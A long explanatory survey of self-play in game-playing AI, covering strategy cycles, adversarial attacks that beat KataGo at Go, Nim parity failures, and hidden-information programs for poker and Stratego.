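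To test this, they built about 1,000 players for each of eight small board games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four, and Go on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards. The players were search programs that looked ahead by different amounts and made different random choices, and some of them tried to lose. The team computed the results between all pairs, found the equilibrium mixture, and put every player in that mixture into a first group. They then removed that group and repeated the process with the remaining players. Earlier groups are stronger, and the size of a group measures how many different styles it takes to cover that level of skill. In all eight games, the groups were largest at middling skill.

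The proposed reason is that there are few ways to play almost perfectly, and few ways to lose to everybody. In between, a player can be good at some things and bad at others, so one player's strength may match another's weakness. Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but the strategies are very odd. Each player first places stones in an order that encodes its identity, then wins or loses on purpose according to a prearranged list. The proof doesn't show that a program trying to win would run into such a cycle.

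A ninth set of players, 900 agents from AlphaStar's league, showed a similar shape. This is weaker evidence, because each agent had trained to beat earlier ones, and that alone pushes the early agents to the bottom. Human games are a better check. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, drew on over a billion records of online games and found the most cycles at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, with fewer above and below. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern for human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

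Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated learning with populations of different sizes, repeatedly replacing the oldest member with a player that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but above a certain size, which depended on the game, almost all reached the best strategies. A learner that starts with more skill should need fewer opponents, because there are fewer styles to cover at higher levels. Search gives a program this head start, which may be why AlphaZero could manage with one opponent, though the team did not measure Go on a full-sized board. Colonel Blotto was an exception because its groups kept growing with skill. A tiny version of poker resembled Blotto more than Go, which suggests that hidden information makes cycles harder to escape.

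### Plain self-play does better than expected

Because of these cycles, many researchers believed that games with hidden information required fictitious play, PSRO or other specialised methods. Rudolph and colleagues tested this belief on five games small enough that they could compute exploitability exactly. The games were Liar's Dice and four versions of noughts and crosses and the connection game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They compared four specialised methods with three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which make successful actions more probable, much as AlphaGo's second stage did. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method in each game, then ran the best five ten more times each. Over 7,000 runs in total, none of the specialised methods outperformed the general ones. PSRO did poorly in three games and only occasionally well in a fourth.

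The general methods avoid the rock-paper-scissors trap by changing the policy in small steps and by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the learner for keeping its choices random. With a bonus weight of 1, the best reply to the half-rock player is about 33% rock, 42% paper and 25% scissors. This policy has an exploitability of 0.09, compared with 1 for always playing paper. After two more rounds, each replying to the last policy, exploitability falls to 0.05, and the policy spirals in towards playing each move a third of the time. In other games, too large a bonus leaves play too random, so its size needs tuning. Rudolph and colleagues used a larger bonus than is usual in single-player tasks, and they suspect that poor tuning had made these methods look weak in earlier comparisons.

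Their results do not settle the matter for all games. Four of the five games resemble each other, the team tested only one version of each specialised method, and longer training might have changed the ranking. But a result from a larger game supports theirs. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for an online war game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The program played only against its current self, and was rewarded only for the final result, apart from an entropy bonus. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

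### Where the guarantee ends

With three players, an equilibrium strategy can lose even if the game is zero-sum. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays them 1 each. Everyone tossing a coin is an equilibrium, and each player breaks even on average. But if two players always choose heads while the third keeps tossing a coin, the third pays out 2 in half the rounds, an average loss of 1 a round. Nobody gains by changing strategy alone, but two players who change together can gain at the third's expense. It is also an equilibrium for all three to always choose heads, or for all three to always choose tails. A player who learned to choose tails by playing copies of itself would lose every round against two players who had learned to choose heads.

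Shared interests cause a similar problem even with two players. Driving on the left and driving on the right both work, but a program that learned one with its copies would crash into people who use the other. The guarantees behind the training methods also weaken outside two-player zero-sum games. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that those for PSRO do not hold there, and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play may cycle forever in a non-zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors.

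Even in chess and Go, the theorem applies only to a player who has reached an equilibrium. Bai and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of games proportional to the number of positions, which for Go is about 10^170. AlphaZero learned from tens of millions of games by treating similar positions alike, and no one has proved how well that works. No one can compute its exploitability either, because that would require finding the best possible reply to it in a game of that size. Its match results show that it beats opponents who try to play well, but not how it would do against an opponent who searches for its particular mistakes.

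## Blind spots in superhuman players

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit the mistakes of the Go program KataGo. The opponent won almost every game.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues froze one KataGo network and trained a second program, the attacker, against it. The attacker learned much as KataGo had, except that it played against the frozen network instead of a copy of itself and learned only from its own moves. The attacker's tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the team had to be able to run that network on any position, but they did not look at its weights.

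The attacker began with random weights and would have lost every game to the finished KataGo, so the team first matched it with early versions of KataGo. They moved to later versions as the attacker began to win, and then let KataGo search further ahead.

The first attacker won through a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and it induced KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the strict scoring rules for computer play. After the team barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. The team then trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and this attacker found a more serious weakness.

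The second attacker won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% when KataGo made 4,096 look-aheads per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. That puts KataGo's exploitability at roughly 0.95 or more, where 1 is the worst possible. With a million look-aheads per move, KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games, and with ten million it lost 72%. Ten million look-aheads take over an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search is not a practical defense.

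The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats everyone else. In the spinning-top picture, cycles occur mainly among players of similar skill, so there is little reason to expect one that includes both amateurs and a superhuman program.

### A ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it (its liberties). The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring at many points but does not. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

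Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without computer help. According to *Human games*, a page of the team's game records, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

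David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network can count a long group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This gives the right answer if the group is a line or has branches. But in a ring, the total can travel all the way round and count the same liberties again, which makes the ring look safer than it is. Wu found that breaking the ring at one point usually corrected KataGo's evaluation, even when the group inside was still surrounded. He was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training would have done little to teach the network a more complicated way of counting.

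In a forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalled that people first noticed the weakness around 2020 or 2021 and that other self-trained Go programs shared it. Nobody seems to have used it to win games before the attacker did.

### Three attempts at repair

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The new networks soon beat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against this defence and two others.

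| Defence | New attacker | Look-aheads per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
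| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Search still helped in some cases. *Beyond the Board* reports that the first attacker in the table won only 27% of its games when KataGo made 65,536 look-aheads.

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* who examined the network's output found no sign that it accounted for the rule there. The exact form of that rule rarely affects the best move in ordinary positions.

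For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds but not the latest one. A separately trained attacker also beat KataGo, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, although the attacker's win rate fell to 4% when KataGo made 4,096 look-aheads. The attackers' rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, and KataGo had to learn these versions separately, though people find them all about equally easy to handle.

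The third defence tested Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program whose network was a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top professionals but had the same weakness. Even the original attacker, which had never played it before, won 2.5% of games when the new program made 512 look-aheads. The way KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points therefore can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

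The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks, and training against a known attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026, but no one seems to have published a test of them against a newly trained attacker. The project's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which may share the same blind spots.

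### Nim and its parity rule

Nobody knows perfect play in Go, so an attack can reveal mistakes but not how common they are. In Nim, by contrast, a simple rule identifies every winning move. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find a winning move, write each heap in binary, as a sum of eights, fours, twos and ones, and count the 1s in each column. Here are heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

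| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A winning move leaves an even number of 1s in every column. The only such move here is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, leaving two (0010 in binary), which makes the column totals 0, 2, 2 and 4. Any reply changes a single heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can then make every column even again. An empty board has only even columns, so the player who follows this rule takes the last counter.

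Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim in *Impartial Games*, which was published in *Machine Learning* in 2026. In the position above, the program gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters, a losing move. Its search tried the winning move once in 65,536 look-aheads and about nine times in 4.2 million.

The program did worse on larger boards. Its value network correctly classified positions as winning or losing about 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% of the time with six, and no better than chance with seven. The seven-heap program's rating against its own earlier versions still rose for about 420 rounds of training, so it was getting better at beating those versions while learning almost nothing about which positions were winning.

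Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position. In a game of Nim with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, a program can become a champion by memorising the right first move, but an expert has to know whether the number of remaining one-counter heaps is odd or even. This is hard to learn from patterns because every heap matters. If one heap is hidden, the rest of the board may not show who is winning, whereas most of a Go board usually gives a fair idea.

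Two more experiments tested whether parity was the problem. On five heaps, Zhou and Riis replaced the neural network with a table that stored each position separately. The table chose moves about twice as accurately as the network, though its estimates of who was winning were not much better. They then changed the rules so that each player could take only from their own heaps. The best strategy in this version is to take one counter at a time, and the original type of network learned it within ten rounds. The evidence that parity is the main obstacle is fairly good on small boards. However, Zhou and Riis used a small network, did not try every design, and do not claim that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim.

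Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proved that a restricted class of shallow networks cannot compute parity on boards of every size. The proof does not cover the networks people normally use, but it suggests a remedy, which is to show the network the previous position as well. If that position had only even columns, the network needs only to work out what the opponent changed. Trained on a million examples from 20-heap Nim, a network that saw both positions learned to restore the even columns, while one that saw only the current position did poorly. The examples were labelled with correct answers, which self-play does not supply.

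### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared AlphaZero-style programs with exact solvers in two other games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, they take turns choosing a square of a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

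Self-play alone produced perfect test games of Chomp on square boards. On these boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. No rule this simple is known for rectangular boards in general, and on these the program often failed at the first move. Showing the program the last few positions, as Riis had suggested for Nim, did not help.

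Kong and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewarded the network for giving high probabilities to the solver's best moves. The search and the training on game results stayed the same.

| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Perfect moves in full games | Perfect moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 61% | 50% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 95% | 100% |
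| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 47% | 40% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 83% |
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 0 of 60 | 79% | 59% |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 85% | 77% |

On the larger Chomp board, the extra training produced a champion that was not quite an expert. It made no mistakes in its own games but missed the best move in six of 35 random positions. In Connect Four, the extra training delayed the first mistake by about four moves on average. The Connect Four solver scores a fast win above a slow one, so some moves counted as mistakes may have been harmless. This remedy needs a solver, which nobody has for chess or Go.

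### Why more wins do not remove the errors

The rules give an exact result for each game, but that result is only a rough guide to how good each position in the game was. In Kong and colleagues' Connect Four games, the player to move won from 14% of the positions that the solver classified as lost for that player, because the opponent later made a mistake. Training then raised the estimated values of these positions when it should have lowered them. The figure was only 3–4% in Chomp, where self-play did worse, so misleading results cannot be the only problem.

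A player can also win with a faulty understanding of the game. The faulty way of counting liberties that Wu describes agrees with the correct way on nearly every group that appears in self-play, so the results barely favour one over the other. Riis drew a similar lesson from Nim in a statement from Queen Mary University of London: "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle".

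Copies of a program have the same blind spots. A copy of KataGo that misjudges rings of stones is unlikely to build one as a trap, so self-play rarely produces the games that would expose the mistake. Adding those positions to the training data by hand helps, but the network must also generalise from them, and KataGo's fixes worked mostly against the rings it had already trained on.

### How much the blind spots matter

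These positions are rare in ordinary play. According to Wu, a notable case of a large ring comes up in top professional Go only once every few years. ELF OpenGo has the same flaw and is weaker than KataGo, but it won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Search also corrects many of a network's errors. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero on a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Its network preferred a losing pawn move, but the search found the winning one after a few look-aheads. But in another position, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after more than a million look-aheads.

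Self-play has clearly succeeded in Go and chess if the aim is to beat people who play normally, and the blind spots barely change that. But the positions that expose these blind spots are rare only when nobody is trying to reach them, and Pelrine could reach one almost at will. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest trying methods designed to approach an equilibrium more directly, such as those used in the strongest programs for poker and the board game Stratego, but neither team tested them on Go.

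## Hidden information: poker and Stratego

AlphaZero relied on seeing the whole state of the game, which is impossible in Texas hold'em poker because each player holds two cards that nobody else can see. Five shared cards appear face up in stages, and there are four rounds of betting. A player may fold (give up the pot, which is all the chips bet so far), call (match the other player's bet) or raise (bet more). If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins the pot. Researchers have concentrated on the two-player, no-limit version, in which a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. It has about 10^160 decision points, comparable in size to Go.

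Von Neumann's theorem still applies to two-player poker, so an equilibrium strategy exists. Finding one is difficult because a search like AlphaZero's can give wrong answers when cards are hidden.

### Positions without a fixed value

AlphaZero's search relies on the network's estimate of each position it reaches, so it assumes that each position has a single value. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives a small counterexample, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any round with scissors counts double. The first player chooses in secret, then the second player chooses. The table shows what the first player wins.

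| First player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

At equilibrium, both players choose rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.4 and scissors with 0.2. Against this mixture, rock earns −0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0, paper earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0, and scissors earns −0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 0. All three moves earn the same, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

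Suppose the first player looks one move ahead and assumes that the second player will reply with the equilibrium mixture. All three moves then have a value of 0, so the search cannot distinguish the mixture of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 from any other and might settle on always playing rock. The second player could then switch to paper and win every round. A better value network would not help, because the zeros are already correct. Assuming that the second player can see the move would not help either, because rock would then lose 1 and the other moves 2, so the search would always choose rock.

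The search fails because the value of rock depends on how often the first player chooses it. Against a second player who knows the first player's probabilities and replies as well as possible, rock is worth 0 if the first player chooses it 40% of the time and −1 if the first player always chooses it. In chess, a winning move wins no matter how often a player chooses it.

Bluffing has the same structure. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and Ann is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, while Bob has a middling hand. Ann can check (bet nothing) or bet 100. If she checks, they compare hands. If she bets, Bob can call or fold. Ann always bets her good hands, and the table shows her average winnings for three ways of playing the worthless ones.

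| Ann bets a worthless hand | Bob always folds to a bet | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 100 |
| Half the time | 75 | 75 |
| Always | 100 | 50 |

If Ann never bluffs and Bob knows it, he folds and she averages 50. If she always bluffs, he calls and she again averages 50. Bluffing half the time guarantees her an average of 75 whatever Bob does. But if Bob plays his best strategy of calling half the time, each bluff is equally likely to win or lose 100, so it averages 0, the same as checking. This means Ann cannot work out how often to bluff by looking ahead from a worthless hand. Her gain from bluffing comes when she holds a good hand, because Bob has to call some of her bets. She therefore needs to know how she would have played one hand to play the other well.

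### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The standard solution is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play that Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007. CFR works on a strategy for the whole game at once. A decision point in poker consists of a player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. For each action at each decision point, CFR keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better the player would have done by taking that action instead of following the strategy.

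The strategy σ starts out random. In each round of learning, the algorithm does the following at each decision point:

1. It works out v(a), the average result if the player takes action a and everyone then follows the current strategies.
2. It works out the average result of the current strategy, v = Σ σ(a) v(a).
3. It updates the regret of each action: R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − v.
4. It sets new probabilities in proportion to the positive regrets, a rule called regret matching:

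σ(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0), summed over all actions b

If no regret is positive, every action gets the same probability. The table below shows two copies of a program learning the double-scissors game this way. The copies always have the same strategy, so v is 0 in every round. Each cell lists the values for rock, paper and scissors in that order.

| Round | Strategy | Value of each move | Regret afterwards |
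|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −2 | 0.33, 0.67, −2 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | −0.67, 0.33, 0.67 | −0.33, 1, −1.33 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 2 | −1.33, 1, 0.67 |
| 5 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, −0.8, 1.2 | −1.13, 0.2, 1.87 |

The current strategy swings from all rock to all paper, then towards scissors, much as in naive self-play, but the average strategy approaches 0.4 rock, 0.4 paper and 0.2 scissors. In any two-player zero-sum game, CFR's average strategy approaches an equilibrium, and its exploitability after T rounds is at most a constant divided by √T.

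CFR is called "counterfactual" because it weights each decision point by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there if the player had tried to reach it. Without this weighting, the player would learn nothing about situations that its current strategy avoids. Going through every possible deal takes too long in a large game, so most poker programs use a sampled version. The pseudocode in Brown and Sandholm's *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) deals one set of cards, tries every action for one player and picks one action at random, according to the current strategy, for each of the others. The players then swap roles. This requires a simulator that has access to everyone's cards and can replay a hand with a different action.

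In 2015, a program called Cepheus used CFR to come very close to solving two-player limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and around 10^14 decision points. No-limit hold'em is too large for a computer to go through even once, so programmers first shrank it by treating similar hands and similar bets as identical. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) tested how much this weakened their programs, using a simple attacker that had access to a program's probabilities but assumed that nobody would bet again after its next action. The attacker beat three leading programs by between 3.3 and 4.7 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand), while a player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75.

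### Three programs that beat professionals

Moravčík and colleagues' program, DeepStack, runs CFR on the next few actions each time it has to act, instead of working out a complete strategy in advance. Early in a hand, it uses a neural network to estimate the values beyond those actions. The network takes in the pot, the shared cards and the probability of every hand each player might hold, and it returns a value for every hand. These probabilities change with each iteration of CFR, so the program has to evaluate the same betting situation many times. To keep its decisions consistent, DeepStack stores the probabilities of its own possible hands and, for each hand the opponent might have, a limit on how much that hand should be able to win.

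The team trained the main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations solved with CFR, which took over 175 years of processor time and half a year on a graphics chip. DeepStack then won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, who consider 50 a sizable margin. The attacker that had beaten the earlier programs lost to DeepStack by at least 350 thousandths per hand. Brown and Sandholm (2017) point out that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game.

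Brown and Sandholm's program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four specialists over 20 days in January 2017 and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. Libratus used CFR to compute a strategy, called a blueprint, for a simplified version of the game, and followed it in the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it computed a new, more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand.

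Libratus could not solve the rest of the hand in isolation, since the right play depends on what both players would have done with other cards. Its calculation therefore let the opponent choose, for each hand, between playing on and taking the amount that hand was expected to win under the blueprint. If a new strategy was too generous to some hand, the opponent would play on with it, which revealed the flaw. In one small version of poker, solving the rest of the hand without this option raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while including the option lowered it to 10. Leaving the option out did less harm in two other versions, and gave the better result in one of them.

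The professionals also looked for bet sizes that the blueprint did not cover. Each night, Libratus picked three that they had used often and tried to compute replies to them. The professionals' search for weak spots thus helped the program fix some of them before the next day's play.

Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player hold'em. Like Libratus, it began with a blueprint and, from the third betting round on, solved the rest of the hand in more detail. It also searched in the second round, but if more than two players were still in the hand when that round began, the search went no further than the start of the third. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* explains how such a shortened search avoids the trap in rock-paper-scissors. Where the search stops, each player may choose among four ways to continue: the blueprint, or a version of it that folds,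 calls or raises more often. A strategy like "always rock" then scores poorly, because opponents can switch to a continuation that punishes it. Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it might hold before it plays the one it has.

In one test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In another, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both margins are only about two standard errors, so this evidence is weaker than that for Libratus. With more than two players, even an equilibrium strategy can lose to opponents who cooperate. The experiments did not test this, because the organisers asked the professionals not to cooperate and the copies of Pluribus could not.

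### How little computation poker needed

Pluribus is known for its low training cost, which Brown and Sandholm put at about $144. They trained the blueprint for eight days on one server with 64 processor cores. That is about 12,300 core hours, close to the 12,400 they report. The $144 estimate works out to a little over one cent per core hour, at the low prices cloud companies charge for spare capacity. It covers one run of blueprint training, but not the earlier experiments or the computation during play.

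| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin per hand (thousandths of a big blind) | Main computation before play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 | About 1.5 million core hours and half a GPU year |
| Libratus | 4 specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | About 15 million core hours |
| Pluribus | 5 professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 12,400 core hours |

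The figure for Libratus comes from Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives about 25 million core hours, apparently because it includes computing done during the match and overnight. By Carnegie Mellon's lower figure, Libratus used about 1,200 times as much computation as Pluribus, even though it played against one opponent instead of five. It also used 1,400 cores during play, compared with 28 for Pluribus.

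Most of the reduction in computation came from better algorithms. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping searches before the end of the hand cut the computation and memory needed for six-player poker by a factor of probably at least 100,000. Changes to CFR made learning several times faster. Pluribus could also use a much cruder blueprint because its search filled in the details during play. After the first betting round, its blueprint sorted all possible card combinations into 200 groups per round, while that of Libratus had more than a million groups in each of the last two rounds. AlphaZero's search would have been unreliable in poker even with its thousands of specialised chips, but a single server was enough for a method suited to hidden cards.

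### Public belief states

DeepStack's network learned from random poker situations, a method that Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go by placing stones at random on the board. Their program ReBeL instead learns from self-play with search, as AlphaZero did, by converting poker into a game with no hidden information.

In a simple card game, each player receives one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces how they would play each of the 52 cards, for example "with a king, raise 80% of the time and call 20%". The referee looks at the player's card and picks an action according to the plan. Everyone has heard the plan and seen the action, so everyone can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card. If a player raises and the plan was to raise more often with kings than with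 other cards, a king becomes more likely.

The two games are strategically the same, but in the second both players have the same information. A position in the second game, called a public belief state, consists of what both players have seen plus 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. Unlike a position in ordinary poker, it has a single value when both players follow an equilibrium from there. ReBeL can so learn these values from self-play and use them in its search, which runs CFR instead of AlphaZero's tree search. Brown and colleagues proved that the method approaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

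ReBeL has no access to a human opponent's plan during a match, so it has to assume one. An opponent could exploit a fixed assumption. In double-scissors, for example, a second player who is sure of the first player's mixture may always play paper because it seems as good as any other choice, and the first player can then switch to scissors. ReBeL avoids this by taking its assumption from a randomly chosen round of its CFR search, which keeps its play balanced on average. It beat Dong Kim, one of the specialists who had faced Libratus, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands. It used far less poker knowledge than earlier programs, but needed up to 128 machines with eight graphics chips each to generate its training data.

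The method becomes harder to use as the amount of hidden information grows, because the network needs a probability for every hand that each player might hold. In Texas hold'em there are 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible hands, so two players require 2,652 probabilities, which is manageable. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, too many for any computer to store a probability for each.

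### Stratego

Stratego players take turns moving a piece on a 10-by-10 board. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. Players can bluff, for example by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong.

DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, introduced in 2022, learned by self-play and used little search during play. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a rival program, report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on a website that most top players had already left. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. Its training used 5.5 billion games and would cost roughly $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, an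 estimate based partly on a DeepNash researcher's memory of how long the training took.

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, searches without listing every possible arrangement. Its training begins with self-play between copies of two networks, one that arranges the pieces and one that moves them. The main risk is that the networks cycle through strategies that beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors, or become too predictable. To prevent this, Ataraxos adds a reward for varied arrangements and a penalty for straying from random moves. Both are strong at first, while the networks change in large steps, and weaken as the steps become smaller. When they weakened too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play became predictable and it stopped learning.

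After self-play, a third network, called the belief network, learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It trains on games between copies of the finished program, for which the simulator has a record of the true pieces. During a match, Ataraxos uses these guesses to choose a move:

1. The belief network generates arrangements of the hidden pieces that fit the game so far.
2. For each possible move, the program plays the game forward from these arrangements, using its move network for both sides. In its main match it looked 40 moves ahead.
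3. It averages the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value for each move.
4. It adjusts the move network's probabilities slightly towards the moves with higher values, and picks a move at random from the result.

Leaving out a weaker pull towards random play, the adjustment in the last step is

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(value of a / c)

where a larger c keeps the new probabilities closer to the old ones. This is how the search avoids the trap in double-scissors. If the network already plays 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, all three values are 0 and the formula leaves the mixture alone. A search that simply took the highest value would lose this balance. In Sokota and colleagues' tests, the move network alone rated 2,095 and the complete search 2,218. When they removed the term that keeps the search close to the network, the rating fell to 1,733, so searching without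 this restraint was much worse than not searching at all.

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for each win or draw. These conditions make the match a better test than a few surprise games, although the attackers that beat KataGo had far more practice. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against visitors.

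Ataraxos's self-play training took one week on 16 graphics chips, and training its belief network took four days on four chips. Together they would cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, not counting the experiments that led up to the final training. As in poker, a better method helped more than a larger budget. Ataraxos played 163 million training games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash. Part of the saving came from training only on moves that had turned out much better or worse than expected, which made each round of learning about 2.5 times faster and taught the network more per game.

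Sokota and colleagues applied the same approach to three other games. In Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per side, the networks without search beat three leading players over 50 games each. The version with search then played Niemeijer, winning 31 games, losing 14 and drawing 5. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, two copies of the program averaged 24.65 points out of a possible 25, though playing well with strangers is a separate problem. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, the program beat the best earlier programs. The theory for two-player zero-sum games doesn't cover Hanabi or *dou dizhu*, so the evidence for the approach in those games is only experimental.

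Sokota and colleagues conclude that large amounts of hidden information no longer rule out strong play, but they limit this to problems with "fast, accurate simulators". Their simulator ran on graphics chips and processed millions of moves a second. It also supplied the true identities of the hidden pieces, which the belief network needed in order to learn. A business negotiation also involves hidden information, but nobody can write down its rules as exactly as those of Stratego, or replay it millions of times with the other side's intentions on record.

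## Long games with enormous numbers of moves: Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, a player makes thousands of decisions before anyone wins. The table combines counts from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues).

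| Game | Decisions in a game | Choices at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 80 | About 35 |
| Go | About 150 | About 250 |
| Dota 2 | About 20,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| StarCraft II | Thousands | About 10^26 |

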